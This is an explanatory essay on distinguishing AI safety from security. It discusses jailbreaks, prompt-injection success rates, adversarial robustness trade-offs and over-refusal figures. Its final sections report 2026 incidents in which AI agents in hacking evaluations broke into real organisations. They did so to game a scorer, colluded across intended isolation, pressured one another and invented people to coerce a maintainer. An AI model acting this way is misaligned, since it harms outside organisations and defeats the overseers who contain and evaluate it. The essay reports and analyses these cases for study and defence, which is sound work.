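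This affects how people describe their tests. AI developers often use "red teaming" to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf points out that in cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. She argues that probing a model explores the harm it might do, which is a safety question, and that "boundary or stress testing" would be a better name. If the supplier of the medication assistant says that it passed red teaming, the hospital should ask whether anybody tested how quickly staff would notice an attack, or only whether the model answers questions like the son's.

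Other users break guardrails for fun. A bored patient might spend an evening persuading the assistant to draft a nonsense prescription. He means to make the system misbehave but not to hurt anybody, and the question "did anyone mean the harm?" has no good answer when there is hardly any harm. The test has to specify whether intending to break something is enough to make the case a security matter. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016 after casual users fed it adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

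The stricter reading is more useful to an engineer. On that reading, the bored patient is an adversary because he deliberately tried to make the system fail. His motive makes little difference to the defence, because if he posts his trick online, the man who wants an opioid prescription can copy it.

Qi and colleagues argue that a model's guardrail is a critical property of the system, and that an attack which breaks it is a security failure even if the output is useless. Critics of research on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around guardrails, often argue that the bomb-making instructions people have tricked models into giving are naive and impractical, so nobody is in more danger than before. Qi and colleagues still think attacks and defences around guardrails are worth studying in their own right, because the harm from a broken guardrail is likely to grow as models become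 more capable.

The critics are right that such a jailbreak may do no harm today, but under the direction test it still counts as a security failure, because someone outside the system has defeated a guardrail that is part of it. A guardrail is only worth having because of the harm it might prevent, but a hospital would much rather learn that its filter fails from a harmless output, such as a prescription for a dragon, than from a prescription for fentanyl.

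### Harm that follows the specification

A system can also hurt people while doing exactly what its owner asked. Suppose the hospital wants repeat prescriptions to go out faster, so it specifies that the assistant should draft every request at the last approved dose, and the supplier builds it that way. A man who takes methotrexate once a week asks for more, and the assistant drafts the same weekly dose. But his kidneys have weakened since his last blood test and clear the drug more slowly, so that dose is now dangerous. The assistant read his message correctly, nobody attacked it, and a filter that compares the draft with the last approved dose would find nothing wrong. Rushby (1994) noted in *Critical System Properties* that even correct operation can have serious consequences if the requirements are flawed.

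Khlaaf argues that much of the AI field has lost sight of this. AI researchers often treat safety as value alignment, which means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. In engineering, a system requirement describes what a system should do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Because intent and needs are subjective human values, she argues, alignment is one type of system requirement. Safety engineers, by contrast, ask what harm a system could cause whether or not it meets its requirements. A developer who equates safety with meeting the intent can therefore declare a system safe without asking whom the intended behaviour might harm.

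In her example, a system requirement for a self-driving car might be that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement would be that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still push a motorcyclist off the road. The equivalent safety requirement for the medication assistant might be that it must not draft a methotrexate prescription for anyone whose blood test is overdue, even if the hospital has clearly asked for speed.

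Khlaaf anticipates the objection that a system with good values would not push motorcyclists off the road. She writes that people who specify values to prevent harm still need a risk assessment, because complex systems that meet well-intentioned specifications can do damage that nobody has explored. This is a good reason not to let alignment replace the assessment, but a weaker reason for her further claim that alignment is not even a part of safety. If training on human values makes the assistant refuse to answer the man's murderous question about heart tablets, that training has prevented a death. Lin and colleagues list alignment among the main areas of safety research, and their account seems more plausible on this point.

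The intent test does worse when the owner knows about the harm. Suppose an insurer runs the assistant and has it delay repeat prescriptions for expensive drugs, expecting some patients to give up and go without. Lin and colleagues' definition of safety excludes this harm because it is intended, and their definition of security excludes it because nobody has attacked the system. The direction test classifies the system as unsafe because it harms patients. The intent test also has difficulty with an AI agent that attacks a company's computers without instructions, since perhaps no person intended the attack.

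### Safety as the prevention of every harm

One way to avoid these disputes is to count every case as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The two philosophers are defining a research field rather than a property of a particular system, but their proposal has clear consequences for both. Work on the misread message, the planted text, the leaked archive and the insurer's delays would all be AI safety. They explicitly include research on resistance to adversaries.

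They defend this "Safety Conception" against two narrower ones. One limits AI safety mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The other makes it a branch of safety engineering, defined by methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. They argue that the catastrophic version separates problems that belong together, since a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of its training text. The engineering version would exclude work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical research on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license large models.

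They also argue that the broad conception would reduce harm more effectively. They imagine three research communities. The first funds projects and consults experts based only on how much they could reduce harm from AI. The second adds a restriction to catastrophic harm, and the third adds a restriction to engineering methods. These restrictions would automatically give some useful work a lower priority, so the first community should do better. But this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. A community that reliably chose the most useful projects would do well under any name. Real funders have to guess which projects are most useful, and a narrower remit might help them guess better about the problems they already know.

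Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this broad conception of safety still leaves out a good deal, such as questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and how AI could improve human life. That answers the charge that every question about AI and ethics would become a safety question, but not the more practical objection, from Lin and colleagues, that a very broad use of "safety" hides differences in method. Lin and colleagues accept that the broad sense can be useful in public debate and high-level policy. But they worry that engineers and regulators who hear only "safety" may choose the wrong tools for the risk, such as a checksum where an authentication code is needed.

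Qi and colleagues describe how different uses of the term "AI safety" could leave a gap in regulation. Some academics might call for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes security. Policymakers who are used to treating the two separately might then write rules that cover only accidents, leaving out security even though nobody argued against it. Some in the security community invite the opposite confusion by treating AI safety as a part of AI security.

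The objection applies more strongly to a promise than to a research field. Researchers can use many methods under one name and tell each other which one they are using. A hospital that reads "our system is safe" has nobody to ask what the word covers. It would be reasonable for a university to adopt the broad conception and for the supplier of the medication assistant to state in the contract that "safe" includes resistance to planted text.

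### Languages with one word for both

English has separate words for safety and security, but the ordinary Chinese word *anquan* covers both, as does the Russian *bezopasnost*. *Anquan* joins a character for peace or calm to one for wholeness, and *bezopasnost* combines *bez*, "without", and *opasnost*, "danger". Both words describe an absence of danger, and neither indicates whether the danger would have come from an accident or an enemy, or whether it would have hurt the system or the people around it. Speakers who need to be precise usually add another word to the same noun, as in the Russian for "information security" and "functional safety".

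Spanish has a similar problem with *seguridad*, which can mean either safety or security. *Safety Versus Security* warns that managers may refuse to fund security work because "Seguridad is already funded" elsewhere. They may also assume that someone with the word in their job title is responsible for both.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), Zhao (2026) proposes that Chinese computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from diplomacy and public protection, for security. Zhao's first example is from February 2025, when the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise national security and criminal misuse. A Chinese translation that used *anquan* in both names would show no change. Similarly, "security-informed safety",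 an approach that brings possible attacks into the argument that a system is safe, becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

Zhao thinks such confusion could affect real reviews. Suppose a carmaker claims that its automated vehicle has a safeguard for every dangerous situation it has identified. An attacker might get past the signature check on software updates and change how readily the car detects obstacles. This security threat would defeat the safety claim. If the review papers describe both as *anquan* problems, reviewers might ask only whether the carmaker's list of dangerous situations was complete, and not for a threat model or evidence that the signature check works.

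China's laws and standards already use *anquan* for cybersecurity, data security and functional safety. Under the proposal, writers would still cite their titles unchanged, but in their own analysis they would add the new term beside the official one and give the English in brackets at first use. Zhao considered *anfang* for security but found it too closely tied to burglar alarms and video surveillance. Zhao answers the objection that *anbao* does not sound like a computing term by saying that "firewall" and "sandbox" did not either.

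Zhao supports the case with examples and general work on how classifications shape organisations but does not count misunderstandings, so it is hard to know how much trouble *anquan* causes among specialists who can rely on context. The new word would also leave the disagreement between the two tests unresolved. Zhao first uses the intent test, contrasting non-adversarial harm with adversarial threats, and then the direction test, contrasting systems that harm their environment with environments that harm systems. Zhao also lists "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and "misuse" among the sources of security risk. A Chinese engineer who adopted *anbao* would still have to decide which word to use in the report about the scrambled file of doses.

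## Robustness to chance and to an adversary

The OECD, the British white paper and the European expert group all use the word "robustness" alongside safety and security. Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably when conditions or inputs differ from those expected. This definition covers both a hurried message in two languages and a pasted passage with a planted instruction, since the developers of the medication assistant probably expected neither. But engineers measure robustness to chance and robustness to an adversary in different ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

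### Two objectives

To train a model, developers choose a measure of error and make it as small as they can. If they are worried about accidents, they can use the average error over the inputs the model will meet in use:

minimise over θ: E[ ℓ(θ, x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, and x for an input, such as a patient's message and anything she has pasted into it. The correct output for x is y, in this case the right draft prescription. The loss, ℓ, is a penalty for a wrong output, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong dose and 0 for a right one. E is the expected value, an average over all the messages patients send, weighted by how common each kind is. With a loss of 0 or 1, this average is the proportion of messages the assistant gets wrong.

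If the developers are worried about attacks, they can let an adversary alter each input before they measure the error:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The new symbols are δ, a change to the input, and Δ, the set of changes the adversary may make. For each message, the adversary picks the change in Δ that does the most damage, and the developers then average the results. Qi and colleagues (2024) describe the ordinary objective as risk minimisation and the adversarial one as a minimax game, because the developer minimises a loss that the adversary tries to maximise. In adversarial training, a common defence that approximates this game, developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right output anyway.

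The two objectives can rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, the supplier might offer two versions of the assistant. Version A gets 1 in 1,000 honest messages wrong, but planted text from the allowed set can make it fail on 400 in 1,000. Version B gets 5 in 1,000 honest messages wrong, but planted text can make it fail on only 50 in 1,000. Version A is better for a hospital that worries only about hurried patients, and Version B is better for one that worries mostly about planted text, so the supplier could truthfully call either version more robust.

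The adversarial objective still averages over ordinary messages, so it doesn't measure the complete worst case. Version B's score of 5% means that an adversary can break 50 of every 1,000 messages. Someone who plants text on a website has to wait for a patient whose message is one of those 50 to paste it in, but someone who writes the whole message can send one of the 50 every time.

The adversarial objective also covers only the changes in Δ. If the developers allowed only one planted sentence in English, a low loss is no evidence that the model will resist a page of planted text in Turkish. They can't include every change in Δ, because some changes alter the right answer. If a patient quotes a new letter from her consultant, the correct draft may be different, and a model trained to ignore such passages would miss a real change of treatment. With photographs, developers can limit how far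 each pixel may change, so that a person would still see the same object. Setting a similar limit for text is much harder.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the supplier tries the assistant on 3,000 messages and finds no wrong dose. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^3000. With p at 0.1%, that is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the supplier can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean tests.)

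A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about 50 wrong doses in 50,000 messages. The supplier would need about 150,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 50,000.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of the messages patients will send. They are not independent if the supplier took 300 real messages and reworded each ten times, since a model that handles one wording will probably handle the other nine. At worst, the 3,000 tests then provide only as much evidence as 300, which raises the limit to about 1%, or 500 wrong doses in 50,000 messages. The result is also much weaker evidence if the developers fixed the failures they found and ran the same tests again.

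The tests are not representative if, say, 2% of patients write in two languages and every test message is in one. The assistant could then get all 1,000 of the two-language messages wrong, and the tests would not show it. A new tablet strength introduced after testing could cause similar errors.

### What an adversary does with a rare failure

A low failure rate on honest messages protects much less against attacks than against accidents. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure expected by chance one time in a million may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger. If the man who wants an opioid prescription finds one message that gets past the guardrails, he can send it again next month. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, so his message might work only half the time, but then he only needs to send it a few times.

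Now suppose the attacker has no such message yet, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 attempts, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%. The supplier needs the same number of tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, because the underlying calculation is the same.

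The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably succeed sooner than the formula predicts, while one who keeps varying an idea the model has learned to resist could fail a thousand times. The hospital might also close the account of a patient who sends hundreds of odd messages.

Planted text is harder to notice, because other people make the attempts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on its tests of the new model) that one instruction on a public web page can compromise any AI agent that processes it. If 1,000 patients pasted the same passage into their messages, and it worked 0.2% of the time, the hospital should expect two wrong drafts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one wrong draft would be about 86%. But they are not really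 independent, because they all depend on the same text, which might work on hardly any of the messages or on nearly all of them.

### What resistance to attack costs

Researchers have tested for some years whether training against one kind of failure helps with the other. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark that adds common corruptions, such as noise and blur, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. According to Qi and colleagues, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed could still protect substantially against common corruptions. A hospital should therefore be slow to discard a cheap safeguard just because a determined attacker can get around it. The filter that compares doses would be worth keeping even if it caught only honest mistakes.

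Training against attacks can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) describes adversarial training as one of the most effective defences, but cites earlier evidence that it worsens performance on unaltered inputs. One likely reason is that models rely on many weak clues, such as a patient's turns of phrase, which are useful in honest messages but easy for an attacker to change. A model that learns to ignore these clues is harder to fool, but has less information to use when a message is honest.

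It's unclear whether the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness is unavoidable given the data or results from the training methods. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) compared the best possible ordinary classifier with the best possible adversarial one in a mathematical model. If an attacker may change each feature of the input by at most ε, the gap in ordinary accuracy grows with ε² in the worst case, so halving ε cuts it to about a quarter. So in theory, a model could be robust to small changes and almost perfectly accurate. The researchers add that practical algorithms rarely achieve this, which suggests some of the loss comes from the training methods.

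Adversarial training can even make a model less robust to some accidents. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, distinguish core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious ones, which merely tend to accompany it. A cow's shape is a core feature of a photograph of a cow, and the grass behind it is a spurious one. They first analysed a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its adversarial loss is:

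c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

Here σ² is the model's ordinary squared error, ε is the attacker's budget, and ‖θ‖ measures the total size of the weights. c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to σ². As ε grows, it becomes better to keep ‖θ‖ small, even if the model's ordinary error rises.

A model can keep ‖θ‖ small by spreading the weight over more features. Suppose a core feature and a spurious one almost always move together. The model could put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each. If the attacker's budget limits the combined size of all the changes (the ℓ₂ norm), ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Splitting the weight lowers ‖θ‖ from 1 to about 0.71, so training favors using the spurious feature. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε at once (the ℓ∞ norm), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights'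 absolute values. That sum is 1 either way, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce ‖θ‖ unless the spurious feature has a larger scale.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, which used two sizes of the common ResNet design, both kinds of attack and five attack budgets. On noisy and blurred images, accuracy fell roughly in step with accuracy on ordinary photographs. It fell further on ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took at home of household objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. The researchers also pasted objects onto both typical and random backgrounds. With random backgrounds, a normally trained ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the same design lost 18.9% after ℓ₂ training with the largest budget. The pattern was less consistent for ℓ∞ training, where only five of the ten models depended on backgrounds more than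 the normally trained ones did.

They also mention earlier pneumonia detectors that relied on markers specific to one hospital and did poorly elsewhere. If the medication assistant learned to resist planted text by relying on its first hospital's standard phrases, it might do worse at a rural hospital. This extrapolates from image classifiers to language models, but the supplier could easily test it with messages from the rural hospital.

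### Whether newer models still pay

Newer models still lose accuracy when they are made robust to attacks, although better methods can reduce the loss. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) studies vision-language models, which process both images and text, and describes some loss of accuracy on unaltered data as inevitable. The researchers found that robustness is unevenly distributed across a model's layers, and that changing the deep layers tends to harm both accuracy and robustness. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, their method gained 10.8% in ordinary accuracy and 4.4% in robustness over a standard method of adversarial fine-tuning. The comparison is with another model trained to resist attacks, so robustness may still reduce accuracy, but the standard method reduced it more than necessary.

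In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) attributes strong robustness in these models mainly to large-scale adversarial training on images and text together, before developers assemble the full model. If that holds more widely, a supplier that adapts another developer's finished model may have limited influence over its robustness.

In language models that the public already uses, the drawback is often that a guardrail blocks harmless requests. Anthropic tested several Claude models as coding agents on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests but carried out only 91.6% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 89.0%, and carried out 99.8% of the permitted ones. The results for Mythos 5 show that the trade-off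 is not straightforward. It refused 90.3% of the malicious requests, only about two percentage points fewer than Sonnet 5, and carried out 99.6% of the permitted ones, eight points more.

A developer can also choose to accept more false alarms. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it set a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks, and that its filters would therefore continue to block some benign requests. Fable 5.2 seems to have eased the problem. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in early testing and considers its safeguards just as robust. Both claims are the company's own, and some of the blocks it avoided may have been correct. If the claims are right, developers can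 improve the trade-off between blocking attackers and helping everyone else.

### One attempt and two hundred

The system card for Opus 5 reports prompt injection results by number of attempts. One benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic selected from a public competition because they worked on several models. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, but the public versions of its competitors' models may have had some.

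Two news reports give prompt injection figures for earlier Claude models. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate on an older benchmark rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Extra safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

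The table's last column applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to the single-attempt rate. The tests differ, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Model and test | After one attempt | After many attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% after 15 |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% after 100 |
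| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% after 200 |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts mostly add successes in scenarios where the attacker had already succeeded. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer is an extreme example. An attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, about nine should have had at least one success, but all 15 successes came from the same scenario. The success rate there was about 7.5%, which gives an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts.

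For a hospital, an accurate average can still hide the one situation that matters. An overall attack success rate of 0.54% could mean that every drug on the list carries a tiny risk, or that attacks succeed only on methotrexate.

A result of zero successes also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as it used a web browser, in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards on. By the same shortcut as before, three divided by 129, up to about 2.3% of scenarios like these could still be open to such attacks. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would be wrong because the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent.

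These figures also do not measure how well a new kind of attack would work. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and adaptive attackers do defeat defences that look strong on fixed tests. Anthropic therefore also tests with attackers that refine their methods, although the attacking program in the coding test had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The results for Opus 5 are evidence of that improvement, but no benchmark could show that prompt injection is preventable in general.

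Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are in one respect harsher than real life, because real attackers do not usually know the details of the system and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. The argument is fair for the person who plants text on the arthritis website, because that person never sees the assistant's drafts. It is less convincing if the supplier built the assistant on a model that anyone can buy. An attacker could then practise on a private copy of the setup for weeks, and the hospital would see only the attempt that worked.

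### What to put in a claim of robustness

If the supplier tells the hospital only that its assistant is "robust", the hospital should ask what it is robust against. For accidents, the answer should describe the test messages, including their languages and sources. For attacks, it should describe what the adversary could see and change, and which safeguards were on. A good result against one route of attack may not extend to others. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

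The hospital also needs to know how often the assistant failed, out of how many tests, and how many attempts each attacker had. It can't reliably work out the effect of many attempts from the result of one. Developers do not always publish this information. When VentureBeat compared four developers in mid-2026, only Anthropic reported prompt injection results by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, Meta relied on a benchmark of 97 tasks, and Google had published no prompt injection test.

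A more useful claim might be that the assistant drafted no wrong dose for 3,000 messages chosen at random from those the hospital received last year, and that attackers who could plant up to a page of text and see every draft got no wrong dose past the filter in 129 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. From this, the hospital could infer that the failure rate for messages like last year's is probably below 0.1%, and that such attackers could probably succeed in fewer than 2.3% of similar scenarios. It would also know to ask for more tests before letting patients attach photographs.

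## AI agents that attack systems without being told to

The adversaries discussed so far have been people. But in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task.

Suppose the hospital turns the medication assistant into an agent and asks it to clear a backlog of repeat prescriptions. One patient's record is locked. The agent finds a doctor's password in an old message, uses it to open the record and finishes the job. The hospital's security staff would see an unauthorised login with a stolen password, but they would find no intruder. "Accident" doesn't describe the login well either, because the agent searched for a way past the lock. The case doesn't fit easily into a distinction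 between accidents and human attackers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In it, an agent must use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate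 them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

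The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

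The agents did all this to get a passing score. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without using the required weakness, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

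### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs. The models were attempting exercises in which they had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left it open.

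Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among runs its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

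*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. Most of the 19 actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets.

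All these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability with some safeguards off, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary products would do the same. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and setup. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions critics who question the label "rogue" AI, arguing that people who ask a model to hack should not be surprised when it does.

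That criticism is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, because the prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. It is weaker for AISI's, because the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, although it did not say how the agents could use the internet (OpenAI, 2026). It is weakest for Hugging Face, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specific weakness in their assigned program.

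### One break-in from three standpoints

Under the intent test, harm is a security failure if someone meant it and a safety failure if nobody did. Under the direction test, it is a safety failure if a system harmed its surroundings and a security failure if the surroundings harmed the system. For OpenAI, the Hugging Face break-in seems to be a safety failure under both tests, because nobody at the company wanted it and OpenAI's system harmed someone outside. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster is harder to classify, because the direction test gives no answer until someone decides whether the agents are part of the system. If the system is everything OpenAI runs, it harmed itself, which the direction test has no category for. If the system is only the cluster, the agents were part of its surroundings and the takeover was a security failure.

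By the direction test, this was a security incident for Hugging Face, because something outside had harmed its systems. The intent test is of little use to a victim. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, from The Record, reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. By the intent test, what had looked like a security incident now looked like a safety incident, although nothing on the servers had changed and staff had to lock the agents out either way. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it could not learn from server logs what people at another company intended.

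Whether the agents' attack was deliberate depends largely on what they had to intend. They clearly aimed to get into the servers, and one noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. That makes the attack deliberate if intending the break-in is enough, but not if the agents had to want to harm Hugging Face, because they wanted information about a scorer. The first standard is the one that makes the bored patient who breaks a guardrail for fun an adversary.

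The direction test surprisingly classes some individual agents' actions as security failures. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If that agent is treated as the system, its surroundings had corrupted it, much as planted text corrupts the medication assistant.

### Goals, malice and adversaries

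The agents at Hugging Face had no hostile aim, but they knew they were intruding. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also said that the AI did not know it was hacking. Later evidence supports Carreira's claim much better than Fortune's.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but rarely held back for either reason. On 11 July, the main day of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board joined in, and a few refused. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to. The three investigators could not read all the text themselves, so they relied heavily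 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they acknowledge that it could have misled them.

Taking a model's account of its own beliefs at face value is risky. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and repeatedly said so in its reasoning. Anthropic has since revised that view. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

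Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. "Recklessness" describes most of the 2026 incidents better than "malice" or "accident", and criminal law has long used the word for conduct between the two.

An adversary acts deliberately and adapts to defences. OpenAI's agents did adapt. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that agents had used to communicate, which wiped their messages, but by 8 July a new set of agents had found another way to use it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Such clues are unlikely to stop a human attacker, who usually already knows he has no permission.

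People who design defences should treat a capable agent as an adversary, because it may exploit any weakness it can find. After an attack, investigators should be slower to assume the agent was hostile, or they may never check whether someone had given it an impossible task.

### Three ways to classify the incidents

One could call the incidents safety failures with security consequences, meaning that developers trained models that behave badly and the damage happened to be a break-in. Anthropic's later assessment comes close to this view, and Anthropic's simulations provide some support for it. In a simulated exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same exercise, so the choice of model affected the outcome.

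The best objection is that better containment would have prevented the harm whatever the models were like. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and the models' behaviour. OpenAI also blames both, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

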